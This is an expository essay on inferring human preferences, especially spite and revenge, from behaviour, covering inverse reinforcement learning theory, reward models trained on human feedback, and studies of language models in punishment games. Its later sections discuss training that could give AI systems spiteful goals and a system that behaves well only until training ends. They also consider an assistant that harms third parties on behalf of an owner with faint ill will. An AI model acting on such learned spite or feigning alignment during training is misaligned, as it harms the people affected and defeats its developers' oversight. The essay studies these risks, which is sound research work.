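|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Follows π whatever the reward | 0 for every action | She never wanted any of it |
| Exactly what she does | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wanted all of it |
| Anything but what she does | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wanted to avoid all of it |

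Applying the planner in a compatible pair to its reward function yields π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself. The degenerate pairs add only a few lines of code to π, so they are very close to the simplest possible. A pair that also distinguished the woman's considered cruelty from her lapses would be more complex.

Each degenerate pair gives the same answer for every action, though the correct answer varies. The pair in which she wants exactly what she does is the most worrying for value learning, because it treats a remark she regretted at once the same as a grudge she nursed for years. It is also close to IRL's original assumption of perfect rationality.

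### Loving harm and hating it

Another result of Armstrong and Mindermann bears directly on cruelty. If a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function is compatible with someone's behaviour, so is (−p, −R). The reward function −R reverses the sign of every reward in R, and the planner −p reverses the sign of whatever reward function it receives and then proceeds as p would. The two reversals cancel out, so both pairs produce the same behaviour.

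Under the Boltzmann formula, opposite preferences can produce the same behaviour. The calm player with w = −0.5 gains 0.5 in utility by paying 1 token to take 3 from a cheat, so with β at 2 she punishes with probability 0.73. If all her rewards are reversed, she dislikes having money and is pleased when the cheat has more, and punishing changes her utility by 1 − 1.5, or −0.5. With β at −2, she tends to choose the option she values less, so she again punishes with probability 0.73. The two descriptions predict the same choices at every price and with every opponent. A helper that assumed the first would look for cheaper ways to hurt the cheat, while one that assumed the second would protect him from her.

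The reversed woman is easy to dismiss because she also wants to be poor, but a more selective reversal is less absurd. Suppose she likes money, wishes other people well and manages her own affairs competently, but her planner reverses the sign of her feelings about others, so she hurts people whenever she would like to help them. Such a planner must exist, since every reward function fits every policy given a suitable planner. The proof that reversal adds little complexity covers only the full reversal. A selective one needs extra code to pick out the part of the reward function that concerns other people, although a single minus sign is enough if the formula has one term for her money and another for the other person's.

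The same reversal makes a kind person's behaviour consistent with cruelty. A man who spends his weekends driving elderly neighbours to hospital may love helping them, or he may want to harm them and consistently act against that aim. His driving fits both explanations, so our reason for disbelieving the second must come from something else.

### What is proved and what is argued

The degenerate pairs and the reversed pair indisputably fit the behaviour, which can be checked in a few lines. The claims about simplicity depend on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann define a "reasonable" language as one in which operations such as reversing a sign or building a degenerate pair add no more than some small number of bits. The propositions follow almost immediately from this definition. The definition is easy to accept for the languages programmers use, in which finding the action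 with the highest reward takes a loop and a comparison.

The reversed pair can have "comparable complexity" to the sensible pair and still be much less probable. If the two reversals add ten bits, a learner that halves the probability for each extra bit will favour the simpler pair by about 1,000 to 1, which would be enough for most purposes. But the proof does not show that the sensible pair is simpler, and even if it were, the degenerate pairs would still compete with it.

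Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They say they cannot easily prove this, because formally defining a sensible pair would come close to solving the whole problem. Their argument starts from how detailed human biases are. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A pair that explained such behaviour as bias would have to specify the size of the effect for each product, and preferably for each person.

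This shows that the sensible pair is complicated, but the policy π is complicated too and already contains everything people do about chocolate and wine. The argument therefore depends on whether the sensible pair needs information that is not in π. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does, because judgments of rationality vary with who makes them. They cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and a 1974 study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, in which people disagreed about the rational choice and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. They add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive people's real preferences from their behaviour without finding one, though they accept that this is not a proof.

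The variation in judgment is the best of these arguments, and it is particularly strong for revenge. Some people regard hitting back as a lapse and others regard it as a duty, so a description of who hits whom cannot settle which it is. If the sensible pair took just 100 bits more to describe than a degenerate one, about a dozen characters of text, a simplicity prior would make it roughly 10³⁰ times less probable. Later observations could not reduce that difference, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

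### Objections and replies

Choosing a programming language that favours the sensible pair would move the assumption about human motives from the planner into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in some languages the sensible pair has the program "0" and everything else is enormously long, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. However, a designer could write such a language only by knowing the sensible pair in advance.

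Other definitions of simplicity do no better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length adds little penalty to the pair in which people want exactly what they do. The planner has to run π again for every action it compares, but a shortcut that needs little code removes most of the delay. Limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the planner that just takes the highest immediate reward, and limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the one that is 0 everywhere. Some people have suggested that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. This would exclude all three degenerate pairs but still allow mixtures of them, such as one in which a woman wants nothing on weekdays and, at weekends, wants exactly what she does.

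On NeurIPS's review page for *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one of the three reviewers complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without testing any humans. This doesn't undermine the theorem, but it has some force against the conjecture, which rests on a selection of other people's experiments. The same reviewer pointed out that existing methods perform well enough even though nobody can guarantee that they recover the true reward. This is right when the aim is only to imitate someone, but it isn't reassuring when the aim is to help her, because the pairs then call for different actions.

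Another reviewer thought the result about regret added little to what Everitt and colleagues had already proved, and that the real contribution was to show that simplicity does not help. This reviewer objected that the draft only assumed that the sensible pair stays complex once the policy is known, but found the authors' reply persuasive and raised the paper's score. The remaining reviewer praised the paper as a reason to study human irrationality more closely.

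People infer one another's motives from behaviour, and they often agree. Those who see a man kick a dog, for example, don't wonder whether he loves the dog and is choosing actions that defeat his own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to people as well as to machines, so people who agree must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a fairly small set of them, together with enough data, would let a learner infer the rest.

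This reply explains why observers agree, but it doesn't show that their shared assumptions are correct. People presumably use their own minds as a guide to other minds, which works well when the minds are alike. Observers can also disagree in the cases where a value learner most needs them to agree. They agree that the man who kicks the dog is not secretly trying to be kind. But observers with different views of authority can draw opposite conclusions about a punisher's motives from the same act, as the experiments on punishment showed. The shared assumptions therefore seem sufficient to rule out the perverse planner, but not to determine whether an ordinary act of revenge expressed a value or was a mistake.

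A learner might also examine a person's internal workings instead of only watching her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, whose hand is so strong that only one unlikely pair of cards would let her opponent, Bob, beat her. Bob has been betting with great confidence, but Alice decides to stay in. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she will, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites here.

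If Alice were a computer program, someone reading her code could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. The same approach might show whether someone who hurts a man expected him to suffer or to benefit. But it works only if the reader knows what the parts of the program represent, and the parts of a brain have no labels. Brain imaging during acts of revenge has the same problem, because researchers must already have a view about how activity in a reward region relates to wanting before they can treat it as a sign that someone wants revenge. Such evidence can still make the perverse planner much less plausible to anyone who shares that view.

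### Planners that are nearly right

Even a planner drawn from the best available psychology will be wrong in places, since nobody has a complete account of how people decide. How much these errors matter depends on how much they change the inferred reward function.

A good fit to a person's behaviour is no evidence that the assumed planner is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) concerns maximum-entropy IRL, whose planner is closely related to Boltzmann rationality. This planner can explain any policy that gives every action some chance of occurring. If the person decides in some other way, the method still returns a definite reward function, but it may not be hers, and the learner may get no warning of the error.

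Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the usual planners are harmless when data are unlimited. If the planner always chooses the best action, no error is harmless. The Boltzmann planner still leads to a reward function with the right best actions if the real person takes every action sometimes and takes her best actions more often than any others. Otherwise it can go wrong. An indifferent woman whose anger makes her punish about 74 times in 100 does not meet this condition, because walking away would be better for her. However long the learner watches her being provoked, it will conclude that punishing is her best option. If anger made her punish only one time in ten, it would correctly infer that she would rather walk away.

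A helper usually needs to know more than which action is best, because it has to weigh one bad outcome against another. Skalse and Abate show that the learner gets the whole order of preference right only if the person follows the Boltzmann formula exactly, apart from the value of β. Take a man who snaps at his brother on 30 per cent of visits and puts sugar in 10 per cent of his cups of tea, and who wishes afterwards that he had done neither. He minds the snapping far more. With β at 1, the formula makes the reward for not snapping higher than the reward for snapping by ln(70/30), or about 0.85, and the reward for leaving out the sugar higher than the reward for adding it by ln(90/10), or about 2.2. The learner correctly infers that he would rather avoid both, but it wrongly infers that he minds the sugar more, because it treats how often he gives in to a temptation as a measure of how little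 he minds doing so.

A wrong β does no harm here, even though β greatly affected the inferences from three punishments, because the learner has unlimited data and can scale the rewards freely. If it assumes β is 0.2 when the true value is 2, it makes every reward value ten times too large but keeps the order of preference. If the designer instead fixes the value of the woman's own money at 1 per token, a learner that assumes β is 0.2 can match her punishment rate of 0.73 only by setting w to −2, which makes her seem four times as malicious as she is.

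The 2023 paper also shows that the learner must have exactly the right discount rate, meaning how much less a person values later rewards, and know exactly what each action leads to. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that being nearly right about both does not guarantee nearly right preferences, although they had presumed in 2023 that it would. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Any error about the discount rate or the consequences of actions, however small, can produce a distance of at least 0.5.

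Suppose, for example, that revenge gives a woman 90 units of satisfaction today and 100 units of regret tomorrow. If she values tomorrow at 0.9 of today, the two cancel out, so a learner that assumes 0.9 can add them to her reward function or leave them out without changing its predictions. But if she actually values tomorrow at 0.91, revenge leaves her 1 unit worse off. With 90,000 units of satisfaction and 100,000 of regret, the two still cancel out at 0.9, but at 0.91 she is 1,000 units worse off, which may outweigh everything else she cares about. Real feelings that large are unlikely to balance so exactly. A designer could exclude such reward functions, as Skalse and Abate suggest, but would have to be sure that the true one was not among them.

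Small errors about the policy itself can be just as damaging. If one woman gains 0.01 by hurting a man and another loses 0.01, then with β at 1 the first hurts him 50.25 per cent of the time and the second 49.75 per cent. A learner would need about 60,000 choices, on average, to favour one account over the other by 20 to 1, and a slight mistake about how people decide could lead it to favour the wrong one. Skalse and Abate prove that every planner whose output changes smoothly with the reward function has this weakness. Their measure of the distance between reward functions treats the two women as complete opposites, even though neither cares much. Confusing them hardly matters if a helper weighs the woman's 0.01 against the victim's interests, but it does matter if the helper maximizes her reward function alone, because then only the sign counts.

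### Evidence that small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful, though they also begin with a worst case. When actions vary continuously, like the force of a push, they can always construct a person who differs from the assumed planner by as little as they like but still causes the learner to infer a badly wrong reward. They do this by altering the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the learner's data, a coincidence they think is unlikely in practice.

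They then prove that, under a condition called strong log-concavity, the average error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average error in the planner, so a more accurate planner lowers the upper limit on the reward error. Roughly, the condition requires that if strengthening a desire has made an action less likely, strengthening it further does not make that action more likely again. For instance, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make her switch back to vanilla.

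Malice can break this condition. A woman with no ill will towards a colleague is polite to him, and one who mildly dislikes him is sometimes rude. One who is planning to ruin him may be polite so that he doesn't suspect her. Politeness therefore falls and then rises as malice grows, so a learner that is slightly wrong about how people hide their intentions could mistake the most dangerous of the three for the friendliest. Hong and colleagues also give a navigation example that breaks the condition, and warn that relying on their result where the condition fails could lead to catastrophically bad inferences.

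Experiments by Hong and colleagues support the optimistic view for simpler tasks. In three small grid worlds, simulated people headed for a goal past lava, and some overestimated their control or cared too little about the future. In a spacecraft-landing game, the learner had to infer where the landing pad was. Ten real people also played, and often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then moved the learner's planner step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The error in the inferred position of the pad fell as the planner came closer to the imitation, with no sign that a small mistake about the players caused a large one about the pad.

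Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions, which can be tiny even when the preferences are opposite. They also object to the assumption that a single reward function fits the data best. The two papers do not contradict each other, since one concerns what a designer can guarantee and the other what tends to happen under favourable conditions. For cruelty, the more important limit is that the experimenters knew where the landing pad was. Nobody knows how much a real punisher wanted her victim to suffer, so nobody can check whether a better planner has brought the learner closer to the truth.

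Chan and colleagues found that simulated learners often coped when they assumed the right bias at the wrong strength, and could sometimes cope with the wrong type of bias too. For example, a short-sighted person may discount later rewards heavily, or may plan only a few steps ahead and ignore the rest. Learners that assumed one of these when the other was true still did better than learners that assumed noisy rationality.

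Chan and colleagues also measured how informative a known bias can be. In a driving simulation, a car merged into traffic, and the learner had to infer which of four sets of preferences the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their preferences, so the learner gained almost none of the information it needed. It gained about half of that information from drivers who planned three steps ahead, because those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake. But the researchers told the learner how far ahead the drivers planned, and a learner cannot infer that from the driving alone without making assumptions.

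### Learning the planner from data

Designers who do not want to choose a planner can try to have the learner infer one, as Rohin Shah and colleagues did in their 2019 paper *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. According to Skalse and Abate, they learned the planner and the reward function in two separate steps and met significant practical difficulties. Hong and colleagues summarise the paper as concluding that biases are hard to learn without prior knowledge, even from demonstrations across many similar tasks. Chan and colleagues report that the benefit over assuming noisy rationality was very limited. Shah and colleagues attributed this to their neural network being brittle compared with exact planning. These results come from one early system, and better networks may have removed some of the difficulty.

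Better networks would not remove the need for assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann, who cite an anonymous draft of this research, mention two. One is that the person is close to noisily rational, so the learned planner starts there and adapts to her behaviour. This keeps the learner away from the perverse planner, but it also inclines it to treat any frequent act of revenge as something she wants. The other is that the learner can first study the planner in tasks where the rewards are known. A learner might watch the woman play cards for money, find out how she tends to blunder, and then apply this to her quarrels with men who have cheated her. This works only if she makes decisions in those quarrels the same way she does at cards.

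More recent work still needs assumptions but introduces them at a different point. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that a method must either assume a planner or learn one from data, and it does the latter by training directly on behaviour with known rewards, however irrational the behaviour. An experimenter can set the reward for a task such as fetching a cup, but for revenge somebody would have to label each example with what the avenger really wanted. A learner trained on those labels could become very good at predicting the labellers' judgements, including their habit of seeing malice in some people and justified anger in others.

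The learner also has to know what people believe. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour also only partly reveals an agent's beliefs about the world, including its beliefs about what causes what. Someone who punishes a stranger may believe that punishment reforms people, and that belief might show in her behaviour only if she learned that it was false.

Other researchers have relaxed the assumption that a person's way of deciding stays fixed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) lets how far ahead people look depend on their situation, which seems promising for modelling someone who plans carefully until she is provoked. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers rewards from people who are still learning how to get what they want, without assuming that they are noisily optimal.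 But any method that infers rewards from learners has to assume that their choices move towards what they want as they gain experience. A prison guard who is gentle in his first year and brutal in his tenth may have discovered that he likes hurting people, or the job may have made him less able to act on the kindness he still feels.

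## What systems trained on human feedback and text pick up

The developers of today's chatbots seldom run IRL on records of what people do. They first train a language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, on an enormous amount of writing. Then they ask people to compare the model's answers, and train it to produce more of the kind people prefer. The model learns from people at both stages, and the comparisons again raise the question of which of people's choices are errors.

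### From comparisons to rewards

Training on text is a form of imitation. If wronged characters in the text forgive their enemies three times in ten, a model that predicts the text well will write about forgiveness equally often. It needs no planner to do this, because it copies what people wrote without separating what they wanted from their mistakes. But it copies writing rather than behavior, and novels, court reports and comment threads probably contain much more revenge than most people's lives do, along with a good deal of condemnation of it.

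For the second stage, suppose a user asks what to do about a man who has cheated her. The model writes one answer that explains how to file a complaint and another that explains how to humiliate him in front of his customers. Raters choose between them. From many such choices, developers fit a *reward model*, a further network that gives each answer a number r. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry formula:

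P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β set to 1. If 80 raters in 100 choose the complaint, the formula gives it a reward ln(80/20), or about 1.39, higher than the other option's.

If 80 of 100 choices favor the complaint, all the raters may prefer it but choose wrongly one time in five. Or 20 raters may think the man deserves to be humiliated, or may have found that answer better written. A reward model fitted to all the choices at once ignores who made them, so the difference in reward is 1.39 in each case. Asking the same raters again would help show which choices were mistakes, since people seldom repeat a mistake but usually stand by a conviction.

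The next step, training the language model to earn high rewards, can turn a small majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model's answers. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The best balance between reward and penalty multiplies the original odds of one answer over another by exp(difference in reward ÷ weight of the penalty). Suppose 60 raters in 100 prefer an answer saying that a robber deserves to suffer to one saying that prison should only protect the public. The difference in reward is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the odds of the harsh answer rise by a factor of 58. A model that gave the harsh answer half the time before this training will then give it about 98 times in 100. A model that gave it once in 1,000 will give it five or six times in 100, so the text the model first learned from still affects the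 result.

### What raters judge

Unlike the cheated woman, raters have not been wronged, and they risk no money, so anger and temptation should influence them less. The developers also know exactly which two answers a rater compared, whereas the robot in the peanut example had to guess which packets the shopper had noticed.

Raters judge answers, not the events described in them. A rater may prefer the more exciting of two stories, in which a bully gets beaten up, without wanting anyone to be beaten up in real life. Developers also write rules for raters, so when a rater marks down an answer because the rules forbid encouraging violence, her rating reflects the developers' view and perhaps not her own.

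Such rules presumably catch most answers that would help somebody take revenge. Retributive attitudes seem more likely to get past them when raters judge whether a criminal sentence was too light or whether a villain deserved what happened to him. Raters may well favour sentences that match what an offender deserves, as participants did in the sentencing experiments by Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson.

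Systems can also pick up preferences from the text they are trained on. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, give some evidence that the effects of early training persist. They used a psychological model of politeness in which a speaker who has tasted a bad cake, for example, weighs being informative, being kind and how she will come across, then chooses her words by a Boltzmann-type rule. They fitted these weights to the choices of two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, during further training with two sets of feedback and two training methods.

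The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training. Feedback that emphasised harmlessness led to more weight on kindness than feedback that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions, but the differences between Qwen and Llama persisted. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the choice of starting model and its original training data may matter more than the feedback. They also cite Christian and colleagues (2026), who trace biases in reward models to the language models they are built on.

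Both models had already been through instruction training, so the lasting differences may not come from text alone. The experiment was also about cakes and poems. If its result carries over to punishment, careful raters would only partly remove a retributive tendency that a model had learned from text.

### How training could produce spite

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) consider human data alongside other possible sources of ill will in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*. They wrote the post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced AI might cause large-scale suffering. They define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate others' preferences, at least under some conditions. This is broader than the sense of "spiteful preference" used so far, because it includes vengefulness and hatred of particular groups as well as general malice.

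Imitation is the most direct way for a system to pick up spite from human data. If developers train a system to copy someone who often retaliates when it does her no good, a spiteful objective may be a simple way to match her behaviour. A system that infers preferences could also find spite where there is none. For instance, negotiators often overestimate how much one side's gain must come at the other's expense, and the system could mistake the resulting behaviour for hostility.

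Training can also reward spite without any human example. Suppose developers keep whichever of two programs finishes with more points, and one program has 10 points while its rival has 11. If the first program gives up 1 point to destroy 3 of the rival's, it wins by 9 to 8. If the developers kept programs for their own scores alone, the same move would only lower its score by a point. Programs may also do better if their opponents believe they will fight no matter how much they lose, and a real desire to hurt opponents makes that threat credible.

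Macé and colleagues add that a tendency can generalise badly. In their example, programs learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal for ever. Once all cooperate, none triggers the punishment, so training never corrects its severity. A network may also learn a desire to harm wrongdoers more easily than a calculation of how much punishment will deter them.

Because of these mechanisms, they suggest that developers could tell the people who provide demonstrations how to behave towards others, and filter out vengeful examples. Developers could also reward programs for benefiting one another and judge them by their own scores instead of their rank. They could replace games in which one player's gain is another's loss with tasks that teach the same skills. They could also search for situations that provoke conflict and penalise spiteful responses.

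Macé and colleagues want systems to be able to deter bad behaviour, so a filter that removed every punishment would go too far. They call for tests that distinguish spite from justified punishment. One possible test is whether a system will pay to punish someone who won't know they were punished, as people did in the experiment by Crockett and colleagues. However, a learned rule about fairness could also explain that choice.

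Macé and colleagues say they are unsure whether their proposals would work. They are mainly concerned with systems whose goals their developers did not intend, and they are not confident that anyone can make such systems less spiteful. If habits formed early in training become lasting goals, developers would have to predict both the habits and the goals they lead to. If early habits do not last, a kinder training objective helps only if the system adopts it rather than just behaving well until training ends. The post is an argument about what might happen and reports no experiments.

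### Language models in punishment games

Researchers have since put language models through many of the games that economists use with people. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested eight models, 100 times each in every game. In one game, the prompt told the model that it had given its partner 50 points and received nothing back. It could then pay 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. In another, the model watched one player gain 30 points by taking from a third, who lost 50, and could punish the taker at the same price. In the ultimatum game, it stated the smallest share of 100 points it would accept. These are the results for six of the models:

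| Model | Punished as the victim (of 100) | Punished as a witness (of 100) | Average minimum offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 | 10.0 |
| o1 | 4 | 59 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 74 | 81 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 100 | 21.9 |

At this price, a learner with only the two-term formula would explain punishment by a welfare weight below −0.2. It would infer that GPT-4o bears ill will towards people who wrong strangers and hardly any towards people who wrong it. Among humans, there is stronger evidence that victims punish than that witnesses do. But failing to share is milder than taking, so the gap between the two games may only reflect how bad each act sounds. The prompts also left it uncertain whether the players would meet again, so deterrence is a possible reason to punish.

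In the ultimatum game, all six models were on average willing to accept less than a quarter of the sum. People very often reject offers that low. A model that punishes a thief 98 times in 100 but accepts a tenth of the money does not look generally vindictive. Li and Shirado were mainly interested in o1, Gemini Thinking and R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. When they were the victims, these models punished less than their counterparts, but R1 punished slightly more as a witness and demanded much more in the ultimatum game. Extra reasoning therefore has no consistent effect on punishment.

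In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared human and simulated witnesses in a larger study. The 1,017 human participants saw one player divide 30 points with another, either equally or with up to 20 points for the divider. They could reduce the divider's earnings to nothing by giving up 0 to 9 of their own 10 points. The researchers put the same 60 decisions to 4,068 simulated participants, 1,017 each from GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

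All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for R1. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as the cost of punishing rose. The models' rate of punishment jumped as soon as the division moved from 15:15 to 16:14 and then stayed high, and cost affected them less than it affected people. GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more. This looks more like a rule that unfairness must be punished than a desire to punish weighed against its cost.

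Liu and colleagues gave each simulated participant a persona copied from a real participant, including age, gender and scores for traits such as sensitivity to injustice. The results therefore partly reflect how well a model can play a particular person. When they left out the personas, the simulated participants' patterns of emotion and punishment were less like those of humans.

Asking the models to rate their feelings made them punish more. Patterns in the training text could be enough to explain this, although Liu and colleagues argue that the result rules that out. People in stories who say they are outraged are also more likely to hit back, so a question about feelings could lead a model to continue that kind of story.

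Experimenters can also induce the emotional state. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), the model Qwen3 assigned harsher punishments in legal cases when the researchers had steered it towards anger. Angry people tend to do the same. This shows that the model links anger with severity, but not that it has a lasting preference for harsh sentences. Repeating the experiments by Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson with a model could help show whether it bases sentences on what offenders deserve or on deterrence.

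Language models can also punish generous players. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had six sizes of the model Qwen 2.5 play the public goods game that Herrmann and colleagues used. The chance to punish lowered the models' final contributions slightly, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, whereas Teo notes that it raised people's contributions by about 12 tokens. In three of the six sizes, players who had contributed more received more punishment, while the largest model tended to punish low contributors.

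Revenge explains part of this behaviour in people, but apparently not in Qwen. The correlation between the punishment a model received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was close to zero at every model size. At two of the three sizes, generous players were already the main targets in the first round, before anyone could have had a grievance. Small models might be giving more points to players with larger numbers beside their names. Teo warns that the pattern changes with model size and wording and needs replication. The program that parsed the answers also counted any it could not interpret as no punishment.

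No published experiment appears to have had language models play a standard money-burning game. The nearest is *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025), which gave eight models choices that affected their own points and a rival model's. In one version, a model could gain 5 points while the rival gained 7, gain 4 while the rival gained 1, gain 2 while the rival lost 2, or lose 1 while the rival lost 6. Under the two-term formula, the last option is best only if w is below −3/4. Llama 4 Maverick moved towards options that heavily penalised its rival, even when that left Llama worse off, while Mistral Small 3.2 remained cooperative.

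The models' behaviour, which Ramamoorthy and colleagues call envy-like, is more simply explained as trying to win. The instructions described the game as an evaluation and told each model whether it was ahead or behind. Giving up 1 point to reduce the rival's score by 6 produces the biggest lead available, so a model that took the contest seriously would choose it even without ill will. Zizzo and Oswald's participants, by contrast, had no contest to win when they burned one another's money.

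### From a model's choices to a learned preference

These experiments record what models do when a prompt puts them in a game. The points are worth nothing to a model outside the game, so giving up 6 of them is much weaker evidence of a desire than a person paying £2. A model trained on descriptions of punishment experiments may also be reproducing what participants usually do. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

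If a model punishes because of a learned preference, it should still do so when the wording changes, when it has no persona and when nobody could learn from the punishment. That preference might have come from text, from raters or from the developers' rules. To separate these sources, researchers could put the same model through the games before and after feedback training. Li and Shirado, Liu and colleagues, and Ramamoorthy and colleagues tested only finished models. Researchers could also test a reward model directly by giving it pairs of answers that differ only in whether a wrongdoer suffers, then varying whether his suffering would deter anyone.

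IRL can also be used to study what a language model has learned, because the model's answers are a form of behaviour. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained small language models to avoid toxic language, using a known reward. They then applied IRL to the models' outputs and recovered reward functions that predicted human preferences with up to 85 per cent accuracy. They also report that more than one reward function can explain the same outputs, a difficulty that also arises when IRL is applied to people.

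This success depended on knowing what to look for, because Joselowitz and colleagues supplied the method with pairs of toxic and non-toxic outputs to tell apart. Anyone searching for a retributive preference would need pairs that separated it from a taste for drama, a rule about fairness and ordinary obedience to the prompt. Otherwise, a model trained to write good crime thrillers would yield a reward function that scores a text higher when the villain suffers.

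## What a system would do with the preferences it had learned

Suppose a learner overcomes these difficulties and infers that the cheated woman places a weight of −0.5 on the man's welfare. Her utility is then her own welfare minus half of his. How a system uses that weight depends on whom it serves. A personal assistant might maximize her utility alone, while a system that ran a city's services would have to combine her utility with everyone else's, including the man's.

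### Serving one person

When the woman acts for herself, her ill will affects what she does only if hurting him is cheap enough. Paying £2 to take £6 from him required a weight below −1/3. An assistant that could arrange the same loss for 2p would do so for anyone whose weight was below about −0.003. If the harm cost nothing, it would do so for any negative weight. Someone whose ill will was too weak for a punishment experiment to detect could therefore have an assistant that ruined people on her behalf.

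The formula also sets no point at which the assistant should stop. If taking £6 from the man is worth the price, taking £600 at the same rate is worth a hundred times as much. The woman may be fond of his children, or may not want to live in a town where such things happen, but these feelings restrain the assistant only if the learner has included them. The man's own wishes do not restrain it, because his welfare enters the objective only through the weight she gives it.

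A common proposal is that a system should pursue what its owner would want if he knew more, thought longer and were more like the person he wished to be. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that this may not help if the owner is a fanatic, since the person he wishes to be may be more zealous. One of its examples is Yigal Amir, who assassinated Israel's prime minister in 1995, apparently in part to make predictions in the Torah come true. His case shows that a fanatic may try to change the world to fit his beliefs, but nobody knows what Amir would have wanted after the kind of reflection proposed.

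### Adding up everyone's feelings

A system that serves many people might maximize the sum of their utilities. If each person's utility is their own welfare plus their weights times other people's welfare, each person's welfare appears in the sum many times, once for themselves and once for everybody who has feelings about them. Collecting these terms gives

total weight on a person = 1 + the sum of everyone else's weights on that person

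In a town of 1,000 people, the other 999 can change this total a great deal:

| The other 999 people's weights on one man | Total weight on him |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 1 |
| All −0.001 | 0.001 |
| All −0.002 | −0.998 |
| 100 at −0.02, 899 at 0 | −1 |
| 100 at −0.02, 899 at +0.002 | 0.798 |
| 333 at −0.1, 666 at +0.1 | 34.3 |

If everyone else puts a weight of −0.002 on his welfare, the total weight is 1 − 1.998, or −0.998, and the best outcome for the system is to make him as miserable as possible. His death might not achieve this, because a man in agony has lower welfare than one who no longer exists.

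Yet nobody in this town hates him much. Each would give up at most 2 units of welfare to reduce his by 1,000. Even at the lowest price in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, a person would need a negative weight on him ten times as strong to burn his money, so all 999 would have left his winnings alone. If the total weight on each of the others is 1, however, the system would sacrifice up to 0.998 units of their welfare to take one unit from him, about 500 times what any one of them would give up to do the same.

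A designer could not prevent this by discarding extreme weights as implausible, because none of the weights are extreme. In a larger population, each person's weight can be even closer to zero. Among a million people, an average weight just below minus one millionth is enough.

Spite is less dangerous when it is scattered over many targets. Stanley and colleagues measured a slightly positive average weight among students, about 0.07. With that average, the total weight on a typical stranger in the town would be about 71, and a few malicious neighbours would hardly change it. This protection depends on the average being positive. If the average were zero, and people's feelings about one another were independent and varied as widely as the students' did, chance alone would give nearly half the town a negative total.

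The measured average comes from games between students who had no particular reason to hate each other, so it does not show that the hated man would be safe. A desire for retribution is more likely to unite people against the same person than sadism is. Sadists may each choose different victims, but people who disagree about almost everything can agree that a notorious murderer deserves to suffer. A system that adds up utilities can therefore do more harm by counting retributive preferences, which more people would defend on reflection, than by counting sadistic ones, which hardly anybody would defend.

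Errors in the learner add up in the same way. The method Stanley and colleagues used underestimated weights on other people by about 0.05 on average. If a learner made that error for every pair of people in a town where everyone was indifferent to everyone else, it would put the total weight on each person at about −49, and the system would try to make the whole town miserable. Random errors partly cancel when there are many people, but errors in the same direction do not.

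This last result is also a reason to distrust the formula. According to the formula, a woman who put a weight of −0.002 on each of her 999 neighbours would accept one unit of misery if each of them got one too, because −1 + 1.998 is positive. Hardly anyone with such faint ill will would agree to that. A weight measured with one opponent probably should not be multiplied by the number of people in a town. This objection does not apply to the example of the hated man, where each person has feelings about only one other.

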